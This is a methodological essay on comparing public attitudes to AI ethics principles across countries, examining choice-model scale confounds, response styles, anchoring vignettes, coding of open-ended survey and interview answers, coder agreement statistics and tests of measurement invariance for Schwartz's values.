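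Carroll and colleagues call this class "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to look after ethics for them. That may be true of some, but the class would also include people who clicked at random or found the descriptions too similar to choose between. The only attention check came at the start, before the choices. Chinese participants were more likely than others to be in this class, so it matters whether it contains people without preferences or people whose preferences the task failed to record.

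### Weights cannot be separated from noise

The same difficulty affects every comparison of weights between countries. In a standard choice model, the probability that someone chooses system A over system B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−σ(V_A − V_B)])

V is the value of each system to that person, the sum of the weights of its principles, and σ (sigma) is how consistently people choose the system they value more. They choose almost at random when σ is close to zero and nearly always choose the system they value more when it is large. The data determine only the product of σ and the weights, not each separately. As *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains, researchers usually set σ to 1, so any difference in consistency appears as a difference in the weights.

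Suppose the estimated weights of privacy and transparency are 1.2 and 0.4 in Country A, and 0.6 and 0.2 in Country B. If one system offers only privacy and the other only transparency, about 69% of people in A choose privacy, compared with 60% in B. Privacy is worth three times as much as transparency in both countries, but these data can't distinguish between two explanations for the smaller weights in B. People there might care half as much about both principles, or they might have the same values as people in A and make noisier choices. Their choices might be noisier because they were in more of a hurry, had a clumsier translation, or cared about something the descriptions left out, such as price.

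Differences in how consistently groups make choices are a common problem in choice experiments. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, reviewed 278 choice experiments that compared groups. Only 18% discussed these differences, and 7% used a formal method to correct for them. Of the studies that tested for such differences, 65% found them.

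Carroll and colleagues found that the four countries differed significantly in "scale and/or preference", but they ran only the part of the test that detects a difference of either kind. The next step would have been to let all of one country's weights shrink by a common factor and test whether any difference remained. The published weights allow a rough version of this second step for Germany and China.

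| Principle | Germany | Half the German weight | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Transparency | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Responsibility | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trust | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dignity | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Beneficence | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

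The standard errors are about 0.03. If we assume the estimates are independent, the Chinese weights clearly differ from the German weights, but not from the German weights divided by two (chi-square of about 9 for 10 degrees of freedom, with all eleven principles included). The published Chinese weights seem to contain an arithmetic error, since they equal the German weights plus China's deviation from the four-country baseline. Adding the deviation to the baseline instead changes several numbers but not the result of this comparison.

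The German and Chinese participants may therefore have had the same priorities, with the Chinese participants choosing less consistently. Carroll and colleagues instead conclude that the cultural environment shapes which principles people value most. Their Australian data support this a little better, because Australians gave avoiding harm about twice the weight of fairness, while Chinese participants gave it less weight than fairness. Less consistent choices alone can't explain that reversal, because they shrink all the weights by the same factor.

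Translation might explain why the Chinese weights fall furthest below half the German ones on non-maleficence and autonomy. The Chinese heading for "non-maleficence" was *wu eyi*, which is closer to "without malice" than to "without harm". "Autonomy" became *zizhi*, the word for a region's self-government, where *zizhu* would have been more natural for a person's autonomy. The bullet points under each heading were more accurate, so this is only a possible explanation. Carroll and colleagues checked the wording by back-translation, but that could easily miss the problem, because a translator would probably turn *zizhi* back into "autonomy". The Chinese participants also came from a different survey platform and were nearly ten years younger on average than the Americans.

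Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating ratios of weights within each country and comparing those, as *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening* recommends. If the systems had prices, for example, dividing the weight of privacy by the weight of price would cancel σ and show how much people would pay for privacy. But the comparison would then be in money, which is worth more to poorer people. Ratios also become very unstable when the denominator is close to zero, as many of Carroll's weights are.

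### One question about AI in 24 countries

The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, now includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries. They sorted people into 11 profiles by their other values and social position, then examined which values were associated with a favourable view of AI within each profile.

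Of those who gave an opinion, 57% thought AI was good. This share ranged from 49% to 62% across the profiles, but profile explained less than 1% of the variation in answers. The best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, although its strength varied. In the most secular and liberal profile, a one-standard-deviation increase in this belief went with a rise of about 17 percentage points in favourable views, compared with about 5 points in a religious profile whose members belonged to many associations. Secular reasoning (distance from religious and inherited authority) went with a favourable view of AI in one profile and possibly with an unfavourable view in another.

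One explanation is that "AI" means different things to different people. Someone who pictures medical research may connect AI with their faith in science more readily than someone who pictures police cameras. The question could also mean the same thing to everyone but be related to different values in different places, just as support for a tax might go with religious belief in one country and secular views in another. A researcher would need several questions about AI to separate these explanations.

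Flanders and Nungsari used logistic regression, which also combines the strength of a relationship with the amount of noise. If people in one profile answered more randomly, all of its associations would look weaker. This noise can't turn a positive association negative, so a reversal would be more informative than a change in strength. But the negative association for secular reasoning was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Only the differences in the strength of optimism about science held up in every check.

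Identical associations in every profile would not have established invariance either, because a translation that made AI sound more threatening could lower a country's share of favourable answers without changing the associations. Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that the translations have not been tested for equivalence. They also found signs that countries handled the question differently. In Morocco and Singapore, interviewers recorded no one as unaware of AI, and in one country the estimated share of people able to give an opinion changed by 32 percentage points depending on how the analysis treated "don't know". The percentages therefore describe a more select group in some countries than in others.

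### When people use the numbers differently

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree, some prefer the ends of the scale and some prefer the middle. In a simple model, each person has a level of concern and a set of cut-points, the levels at which their answer changes from 4 to 5 or from 5 to 6. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* notes that traits such as age, culture and nationality may affect both the cut-points and what the researcher wants to measure.

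Subtracting averages corrects for a general tendency to choose high numbers, as with the German–American ratings, but it also removes any real difference in overall concern. A tendency to choose the ends of the scale is harder to correct, because it raises the average for popular principles and lowers it for unpopular ones. People in a country with this tendency would seem to care more about privacy and less about solidarity than people in a neighbouring country, even if both groups had the same opinions.

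**Anchoring vignettes** are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. A survey about privacy concern might describe Ana, who never thinks about what an AI service does with her messages, Ben, who checks the settings but uses the service anyway, and Carla, who refuses to use any service that stores her messages. Suppose a respondent in Country A rates their own concern at 6, and rates Ana, Ben and Carla at 3, 5 and 7. A respondent in Country B rates their own concern at 5, and the other three at 2, 4 and 6. Their self-ratings differ by a point, but both respondents place themselves between Ben and Carla.

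*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes how three vignettes turn a five-point answer into a seven-point one. People score 1 if they rate themselves below the lowest vignette, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between it and the next, and so on up to 7 if above the highest. Both respondents in the example would score 5. The score becomes ambiguous if someone gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order.

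The method depends on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone sees the same level of concern in each description. *Response consistency* means people apply the same standard to Ana, Ben and Carla as to themselves. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both with older adults in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and memory for comparison. Both assumptions failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some countries. There is no objective measure of concern for fairness, so researchers studying AI ethics could not run the same test of response consistency.

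Meeting one of the two assumptions can also make the other harder to meet. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* points out that more detail helps everyone understand a vignette in the same way, but makes the imaginary person less like the respondent, who may then judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried pictures instead of text, partly because vignettes take up so much survey time. Difficulty climbing stairs is easy to draw, but it's hard to see how a picture could show concern about biased loan decisions.

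Vignette equivalence is the bigger worry for AI principles. A vignette about fairness has to describe someone who cares a lot about it, perhaps a manager who refuses to use hiring software without quotas. Respondents who think quotas are unfair would see that manager as caring very little about fairness. Vignettes can correct for differences in how people use the rating scale only if people already agree on what the principle means. They could still help find disagreements, since people who rank the vignettes differently probably have different ideas of fairness.

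**Ranking**, or picking a top five as in Jakesch's survey, removes the effect of a preference for high numbers, because nobody can put everything first. But ranks don't show the overall level of concern. Someone who is very worried about all 12 values and someone who finds them all trivial could give the same ranking, so researchers can use ranks to compare priorities but not to say that one country cares more than another. Ranks also depend on which items are listed. If a survey splits fairness into "non-discrimination" and "equal access", people who care about fairness may divide their support between the two, and both could fall below privacy. Ordinary factor models are also unsuitable for ranks, because moving one item up pushes another down, so the items can't vary independently.

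**Best–worst choices** are a compromise for long lists of principles. People see a few principles at a time and choose the most and least important, and a model combines the choices into weights. Picking two from a set of four is easier than ranking eleven. The usual model assumes that people use the same standard for both choices, only in reverse. That may not hold if they pick the most important principle based on their values and the least important because they didn't understand its description.

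Noise is also a problem in best–worst choices. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* warns that if some people choose more consistently than others, those differences can bias estimates of their preferences, and that the bias can be very large. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, a Finnish study, used a model that adjusts for differences in consistency between subgroups. A cross-country survey of AI principles would need to do the same.

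Researchers could learn more by giving the same people two of these tasks, such as ratings and best–worst choices. If people in one country rate every principle lower but their best–worst choices match those of people elsewhere, their priorities are probably similar. They may be less concerned about AI ethics overall, or they may just avoid high numbers. If fairness comes lower in both tasks, response style is an unlikely explanation. A narrower translation of "fairness" would still lower it in both, so researchers would need cognitive interviews to find out how people understood the word.

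## Sorting people's own words into value categories

An open question lets people name their own concerns instead of rating a translated word such as "fairness." But to compare countries, researchers must sort the answers into categories and count them. This sorting can produce different percentages for two countries even when people in both want the same thing.

Three large studies sorted open-ended answers in this way. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a dataset that pairs people's responses to a survey about AI with their chatbot conversations. Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, coded the AI issues that Germans named in 15 surveys in 2020 and 2021. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports interviews that the company's model, Claude, conducted with its users during one week in December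 2025.

| | PRISM | German surveys | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers | 14,988 adults with internet access | 80,508 Claude users, in 70 languages |
| Form of answer | Two to five sentences | Up to three short answers | A chat with follow-up questions |
| Source of the categories | A theory of human values, adapted | The answers, plus Jobin's principles | Clusters of similar answers |
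| Coder | A researcher, compared with a second person and a language model | Two people | Claude |
| Labels | Several per answer | One per answer | One main wish, several concerns |
| Agreement reported in the main text | Kappa of 0.49 to 0.55 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 | None |

### What the question brings to mind

PRISM participants imagined instructing an AI model how to behave, and described the traits it should always have and the behaviour they didn't want. The German participants named the AI issues that had recently concerned them most. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later what kind of AI development would go against their values.

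The choice of question can make a value seem important or irrelevant. No PRISM participant requested "meaning in life," which in that study meant an AI that seeks a sense of purpose, but almost 12% of Anthropic's interviewees worried that AI would take away people's purpose or devalue creative work. This difference doesn't show that Claude users care more about meaning than crowdworkers do.

Privacy had the largest weight in Carroll and colleagues' choice experiment, but only 2% of PRISM participants asked for it. Germans who were given a list of principles for judging tax-fraud software cared most about accountability. But when Kieslich and colleagues asked Germans an open question, accountability, fairness and transparency were among the least mentioned ethical issues. About half of that sample said no AI issue had concerned them, and only 6% mentioned an ethical one.

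Open questions measure what is on people's minds, which is different from what they value. In PRISM, answers averaged 40 words, and the survey of about 20 questions took a median of 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may leave out features they take for granted. People in a country with a strong data-protection law might mention privacy less often because the law works, or more often because newspapers keep writing about it.

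The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. The PRISM question gave "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example of contexts in which AI might behave differently. Twelve percent of participants then got the label "customisation," which covers requests for different behaviour in professional and storytelling settings. Some of them may just have been following the example.

In Anthropic's interviews, the follow-up questions changed what people said they wanted. Many interviewees began with productivity, and Claude then asked what being more productive would make possible. Some people who wanted to automate emails turned out to want more time with family, which belongs under "time freedom" instead of "professional excellence". If Claude asks less skilful follow-up questions in Swahili than in English, or if people in some countries find such questions too personal, more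 of those interviewees' answers will stay under "professional excellence".

The blogger benn reports in *Compacting* that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and excluded about 32,000 of the interviews (29%) from its count as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal." This filter is sensible, but it may remove more people in countries where users write tersely to a chatbot.

### What the codebook can record

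Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took their categories from ValueCompass, a framework based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and designed to compare people's values with those of language models. They added two categories, one for AI that imitates humans and one for AI that seeks a relationship with the user. They also changed three others, for example by redefining "social order" as support for guardrails on AI.

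The final table has 51 categories, ten of which had no requests: democracy, wealth, forgiveness, inner harmony, meaning in life, returning favours, self-respect, a sense of belonging, social recognition and a world of beauty. (The text of the paper lists only nine, leaving out democracy.) These zeros reveal very little about the participants' values, because Schwartz's theory is about what people want in their own lives, whereas the question was about how a machine should behave. Someone can care deeply about inner harmony without wanting a chatbot to have it.

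Several AI principles had no category of their own. The "interpretability" label combined requests for AI to be open about its methods or sources with requests for short, plain answers, so its 19% can't be used as a figure for transparency. Accountability had no code either, because "responsible" meant reliably fulfilling obligations. Most requests for safety went under "national security family," a name taken from the theory. That category covered warnings about violent content, refusing to help terrorists, and five references to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

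Some categories were also very close in meaning. "Truthful" meant relying on accurate, verifiable facts, and "honest" meant being truthful in words and actions. Truthfulness ranked first with 49% and honesty eleventh with 9%, but "tell the truth" could fit either category. The language model's instructions included an example that counted the phrase as "truthful." Coders working in another language might count it as "honest," and people in that country would then seem to value honesty more and truthfulness less.

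The German codebook used Jobin's principles for ethical issues and added surveillance, manipulation and a general code for ethics. Each answer could get only one of its 49 codes, so the coders chose the one that was more detailed or that the respondent had emphasised. They would code "ethical issues due to autonomous driving" as ethics. But the answer "self-driving cars" would get the code for that application, even if the respondent was worried about who is liable for a crash. If people in one country tend to name technologies and people in another tend to name principles, the second group will look more concerned about ethics.

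Anthropic derived its categories by clustering the answers, so it didn't have to force them into a theory of values. However, about 38,000 of the 80,508 interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe, so a wish common there is more likely to form its own cluster than one common in Central Asia. Categories built from answers can also get worse as more answers are added. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first had a language model write its own codebook as it read answers one by one, and the codes began well but became too broad or repetitive. Anthropic used a different procedure, so its categories may not have this problem, but it is a reason to check them.

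A broad category such as "financial independence" can hide differences in what people value. It was the main wish of 15% of interviewees in East Asia, the highest share of any region, compared with about 10% worldwide. Anthropic notes that East Asian users often connected money with obligations to their family. One Korean user wanted to pay for their parents' retirement. An entrepreneur in Honduras, quoted under the same heading, imagined "relaxing while my AI gets the work done." The same problem arose with filial piety, but here the detail that the category leaves out is in the transcripts, so someone could go back and code it separately.

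The number of labels allowed per person also affects the results. Learning was the main wish of 8% of interviewees, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit. Time freedom was the main wish of 11%, while half mentioned saving time. If learning is the main wish of few people in a region, they may not be interested in learning with AI, or they may be very interested but want to start a business even more.

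### What people meant by "truthful"

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of PRISM participants requested. Most of the 729 people who did so simply used a word such as "factual" or "accurate." Those who explained themselves had different ideas of how an AI should decide what is true:

- Some wanted sources, preferably reliable ones or a consensus of experts.
- A smaller group pointed to procedures such as peer review and fact-checking.
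- Others wanted all sides of an issue, so that they could make up their own minds. One asked for "multiple worldviews" to get equal weight.
- Some wanted facts even when they are unpopular, and told the AI to reject political correctness or censorship.

Many also asked the AI to admit when it doesn't know.

These requests can conflict. If someone asks whether COVID vaccines are safe, an answer that reports the expert consensus would satisfy people who want expert sources but disappoint those who want critics of the vaccines to get equal weight. Someone who distrusts official opinion might consider that answer untruthful. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about this and took the correct replies for propaganda. A developer who knows only that 49% want truthfulness doesn't know which answer to train the model to give.

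Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not count how many people held each of these views or compare the views across regions. People in two countries with the same percentage for truthfulness could therefore want quite different things. Adding subcategories would help only a little, because most people gave just an adjective. Follow-up questions like those in Anthropic's interviews would work better.

The PRISM data also allow a test of whether the label predicts behaviour. If it does, people who asked for truthfulness should prefer the more accurate of two replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran only a small exploratory check and did not link it to the labels. In 50 conversations they found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained errors, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Those users may still have cared about truth, since people often cannot tell which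 reply is wrong.

### What agreement between coders shows

Coders can read the same answer differently, so researchers measure how often they agree, usually with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. In the PRISM study, one researcher coded all 1,500 answers and a second person independently coded 10% of them. The weighted average kappa across categories was 0.49 between the two human coders. Between human and language model, it was 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 on the full dataset.

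A kappa of 0.49 leaves a lot of disagreement. If two coders each give a label to 20% of the answers, they would agree on 68% of answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 means they agree on about 84%. Most of that agreement is on answers that neither of them labelled. Of the answers that one coder labelled, the other left about four in ten unlabelled.

The higher agreement between human and model doesn't show that the model is a better coder than the second person. The first researcher had seen the model's labels before coding the full dataset, and reports having become more alert to requests for obedience as a result. Nine of the model's ten most common values matched the researcher's, but the model assigned more labels overall, so it would be a mistake to compare a country coded by a model with one coded by a person.

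Kieslich and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.90. This measure (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. But the German coders had an easier job because they had developed the codebook together, each short answer needed only one code, and all the answers came from a single country.

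The test of coder agreement used 150 answers. Judging by the full dataset, only about 15 of these would have concerned ethics, spread over about a dozen codes. The most common topic by far was autonomous driving, which is easy to recognise. So although an alpha of 0.82 is good evidence that the coders could tell self-driving cars from job losses, it is almost no evidence that they could tell fairness from accountability.

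Even perfect agreement between coders (a kappa of 1) would establish reliability but not construct validity, because coders can agree on a wrong label. For example, two coders in Oxford might both label an Indian activist's request for fair AI as equal treatment when the activist meant quotas. Adding coders with the same training, or a language model that learned from the same kind of text, would not fix this. Researchers could instead ask people whether the label fits what they meant, or have coders from several countries label the same answers. If coders disagree more between India and Britain than within each country, the disagreement is probably cultural.

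Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the main coder as a Latin American woman who distrusts universalist claims and had never coded open answers. They trace much of the coders' disagreement to stable differences in how each understood certain codes, notably "customisation" and the one for being helpful and caring. Discussing the codebook beforehand would probably have raised kappa, but it could have led one coder to adopt the other's reading.

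### When a coder works better in one language

A coder may recognise a value more reliably in some languages than in others. The PRISM model, for instance, had instructions to label only what a person stated explicitly. This rule prevents guesswork, but people who phrase their wishes indirectly will receive fewer labels, and indirect phrasing may be more common in some languages.

As an example, suppose 40% of people in each of two languages express concern for privacy. The coder wrongly gives the label to 5% of the other answers in both languages. It catches 90% of the true cases in Language A but only 60% in Language B. The reported shares are then

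A: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39

B: 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.27

People in Language B seem much less concerned about privacy, although there is no difference at all.

An overall kappa may not reveal the problem. Compared with a coder who makes no mistakes, this one has a kappa of 0.85 in Language A and 0.58 in Language B. If 90% of the checked answers are in Language A, the pooled kappa is 0.83, and a reader would reasonably think the coding was fine. Percentage agreement is even less informative for rare categories. Surveillance and privacy came up in 13% of Anthropic's interviews, so a classifier that never used that label would still be correct for about 87% of them.

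A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (reported share − false-label rate) / (catch rate − false-label rate)

This gives (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40 for Language A and (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.40 for Language B. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The error rates must come from hand-coded answers, and each language needs its own. Suppose there are 10,000 answers in each language and a researcher hand-codes a random 300. In Language B, about 120 of these would express concern for privacy, and the coder would have caught 72 of them. The catch rate is then 60%, give or take 9 percentage points, and the corrected share is 40%, give or take about 7. The 300 hand-coded answers alone would give 40% with a margin of only 5.5 points, so the formula makes the estimate less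 precise. The formula is more useful when the error rates come from another study.

With a random hand-coded sample, it is better to check labelled and unlabelled answers separately. In Language B, 81 of the 300 would have the label, and 72 of those (89%) would deserve it. Of the 219 without the label, 48 (22%) should have had it. Applied to all 10,000 answers, these rates give

0.27 × 0.89 + 0.73 × 0.22 ≈ 0.40

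with a margin of about 4.4 points. The margin in Language A is about 3. The estimated difference between the two languages would then be close to zero, give or take 5.4 points, which is precise enough to expose the false gap of 12. To detect a real difference of 3 or 4 points, the researcher would need to hand-code about 1,000 answers in each language.

Rare categories require more hand-coded interviews. Estimating a catch rate of 60% to within 10 points takes about 90 true cases. About 13% of people mention surveillance and privacy concerns, so finding 90 cases would mean hand-coding about 700 interviews per language. Doing this for 70 languages would take nearly 50,000 interviews, more than half of Anthropic's collection, and many of the languages probably don't have 700. Checking only the ten largest languages is more realistic, and comparisons should be limited to those.

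All of this assumes the hand coders are right. If coders in Language A count a complaint about nosy relatives as concern for privacy and coders in Language B don't, the correction will make their disagreement look like a difference between the two populations. Two people who read the same English answers had a kappa of 0.49, so this assumption needs checking before anyone corrects the totals.

### Reading the regional differences

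Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compared regions with regressions that also included other characteristics, such as education.

| Region | Value | Difference in requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | Prudence (thinking critically, admitting uncertainty) | +21 |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | +19 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Customisation | +9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Diversity of viewpoints | −8 |
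| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13 |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the analysis as exploratory, and it should be used only to generate hypotheses. It tested 13 values against 10 background characteristics, which makes 130 tests. Even if none of the characteristics made any difference, six or seven tests would be significant at the 5% level. Only the Germanic and Nordic results would survive a strict correction for that many tests, and even they look stronger than they should because the same data helped to select the variables. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale connect the German result with a claim that Germans are fundamentally sceptical about machines, and say they are unsure how to interpret the others.

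Unequal coding is an unlikely explanation for the Latin American result. If half of all participants wanted truthfulness, a coder who caught 90% of the requests elsewhere would have to catch only about 63% among Latin Americans to produce a gap of 13 percentage points. Such a large difference is unlikely because the usual request is a word like "accurate," and everyone wrote in English. Chance or a difference in what came to mind first to participants is more plausible.

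Using English also limits who is in the sample. An English-speaking crowdworker may have more in common with crowdworkers elsewhere than with neighbours who speak no English. The data come from 75 countries, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that only one is in Africa and two are in South America. The results for "Sub-Saharan Africa" and "Latin America" should therefore not be read as describing those regions.

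Anthropic's interviews have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. People could use their own language. The regional samples are large, so chance explains little of the difference between regions, but unequal coding could explain more. The interviewees were also active Claude users who chose to take part. benn quotes Anthropic's description of the classifiers as "hand-validated," but the main article doesn't report their accuracy in any language.

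Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, acknowledges that Claude's inferences about people's jobs and circumstances could be wrong. It also notes that the measures depend on what people happened to mention, and recommends confirming the findings in structured surveys. The same caution applies to the regional comparisons.

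Concerns were less common in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies see technology as a way to get ahead, and that AI has not yet affected as many jobs there. Both explanations are reasonable, but shorter answers, or a classifier that misses more in some languages, would also make every concern appear less common. Either could also affect the share of interviewees with negative views of AI in general, which ranged from 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe, a gap about as large as the false one in the example.

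The East Asian results are harder to explain by classifier error, because some concerns were less common there and others more common. Only 7% of East Asian interviewees raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 17% in Western Europe, but 18% worried that AI would weaken their own thinking, slightly more than the 16% worldwide. A classifier that missed more of everything in East Asian languages would have lowered both East Asian figures. To produce the privacy gap on its own, it would have had to miss about six in ten East Asian mentions of surveillance and privacy, even if it caught every one in Western Europe.

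East Asian users therefore probably did bring up surveillance and privacy less often, which would explain at least part of the difference, but they may care about privacy just as much. The category covers mass surveillance, data exploitation and authoritarian control, so a user in Seoul who worries about a parent reading their chats might not get the label. Korean and Japanese coders could look for such cases among the interviews that Claude left unlabelled.

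## What decades of cross-cultural values surveys found

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, the source of the PRISM study's categories, across countries. Questionnaires on general values have had larger samples, more careful translation and more rounds of revision than most questionnaires on AI principles, so their record is a reasonable guide to what will happen when researchers compare countries on fairness or privacy in AI. In most tests of Schwartz's theory, items grouped in much the same way and had similar loadings across countries. Intercepts were rarely equal, so most national averages were not strictly comparable.

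Even this record covers only a minority of the research. Byrne and van de Vijver cite a count in which only 17% of studies in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, which specialises in comparing cultures, had tested for invariance.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory defines values as desirable goals that guide people's lives across situations. It arranges ten values in a circle (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008, *Bringing Values Back In*). Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action can serve both. Someone who wins a promotion, for example, gains personal success (achievement) and authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing success leaves less time for helping friends (benevolence).

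The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and the borders between the ten values are drawn for convenience. The theory therefore predicts that neighbouring values will be hard to tell apart in a questionnaire. Jobin's list of AI principles doesn't predict which principles will be hard to tell apart.

| Part of the circle | Values | Merged in the 20-country test |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | None |
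| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement with power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Conformity with tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Universalism with benevolence |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement, and it stayed separate.

The test used the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which 39,596 people in Israel and 19 European countries read 21 short portraits of imaginary people. One portrait begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." Respondents rated how much each person was like them on a six-point scale. Three portraits measured universalism, and two measured each of the other values.

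Davidov and colleagues first analysed each country separately. In every country, at least two pairs of values were too closely related to separate, which left five to eight distinct values. Across all the countries they merged 61 pairs, 59 of them neighbours on the circle. For the joint analysis they merged the three pairs in the table, which left seven values, and let four items also load on a second value.

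This model had a CFI of 0.91. Requiring equal loadings left it at 0.91, but requiring equal intercepts cut it to 0.82. RMSEA rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, so the last model would have passed on that measure. Davidov and colleagues rejected that model anyway and advised against comparing averages on the seven values across all 20 countries.

The mergers may reflect the questionnaire more than Europeans' values. Two items are a weak basis for a factor, as the German engineering scale showed, and a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire separated all ten values. But the mergers are still a problem for anyone who uses the short version. Universalism covers the welfare of all people, and benevolence covers the welfare of people one knows. A score that merges the two can't distinguish someone who wants justice for strangers from someone who is devoted to family.

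Comparing fewer countries at a time worked better. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues got an acceptable fit by letting the intercepts of five items differ and keeping the others equal. In that model, people in Spain gave security 0.91 points more importance than people in Denmark did, and people in Denmark gave hedonism 0.40 points more. Denmark and Belgium were comparable on all seven values, but Belgium and Spain were comparable on only five. Checking every pair of countries this way would take 190 analyses. Only two items measure security, so an answering habit or a translation that raised scores on both in Spain would look the same as a stronger wish for security.

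Later researchers tried not requiring exact equality. In *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues applied the approximate Bayesian method to 274,447 respondents from the 15 countries that took part in all six rounds of the survey. They grouped the values into the four parts of the circle. Approximate invariance held in almost every round for openness to change and self-enhancement, but only in some countries for self-transcendence and conservation.

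*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality and values questionnaires, reports different results for the same 21 items. It reports partial scalar invariance for self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation, but only equal loadings for openness to change. The two sources agree only on self-enhancement. The other source's results support comparing countries on openness to change, while the review's results caution against it, probably because the underlying studies used different methods and countries.

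### Nineteen values in 49 groups

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. One of them, "universalism-concern", is a commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people, which makes it the closest of the 19 to fairness in AI guidelines. The new questionnaire has 57 items, three per value. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions.

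The extra items helped. Most values were distinguishable from their neighbours in most groups, and the order of the values around the circle matched the theory when the researchers pooled the groups. The self-transcendence values, including universalism-concern, had the best fit. Humility was the weakest value, with an average alpha of only 0.47. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), reports that the questionnaire also measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people, all in China.

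Equal loadings held for three of the four parts of the circle, though only just for openness to change, where CFI fell by 0.011 against a limit of 0.01. The model for the fourth part, self-enhancement, fitted poorly even before Schwartz and Cieciuch required equal loadings, and fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel. Fit was better in countries with a higher Human Development Index (a United Nations measure of income, health and education), which had a correlation of 0.55 with CFI.

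Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest, such as wealth and success, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. The Ghanaian and Israeli Arab samples averaged 23 and 22 years old, so they may have been mostly students, who are not necessarily poor. A simpler possibility is that the items work best in countries like those where researchers developed them.

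The test for equal intercepts failed in all four parts of the circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch nevertheless say that equal loadings are enough to compare value "hierarchies", the order of importance within each group. That seems too lenient. If a translator makes the tradition items sound more old-fashioned in one language, tradition will rank lower in that country even though the loadings are unchanged.

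How much a translation error matters depends on how far apart two values are. Schwartz and Cieciuch subtracted each person's average answer from that person's scores, so a positive score means that a value matters more to someone than their other values do on average. In the median group, caring for people close to oneself scored 0.79 and power over others scored −1.40. Only an enormous translation error would reverse that order. Tolerance scored 0.37 and a safe society scored 0.32, so a slightly stronger word could easily swap them. The same is true of rankings of AI principles. In the choice experiment by Carroll and colleagues, a modest wording error probably wouldn't change a country's order of privacy and solidarity, but it might change its order of fairness and transparency.

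### The World Values Survey and moral foundations

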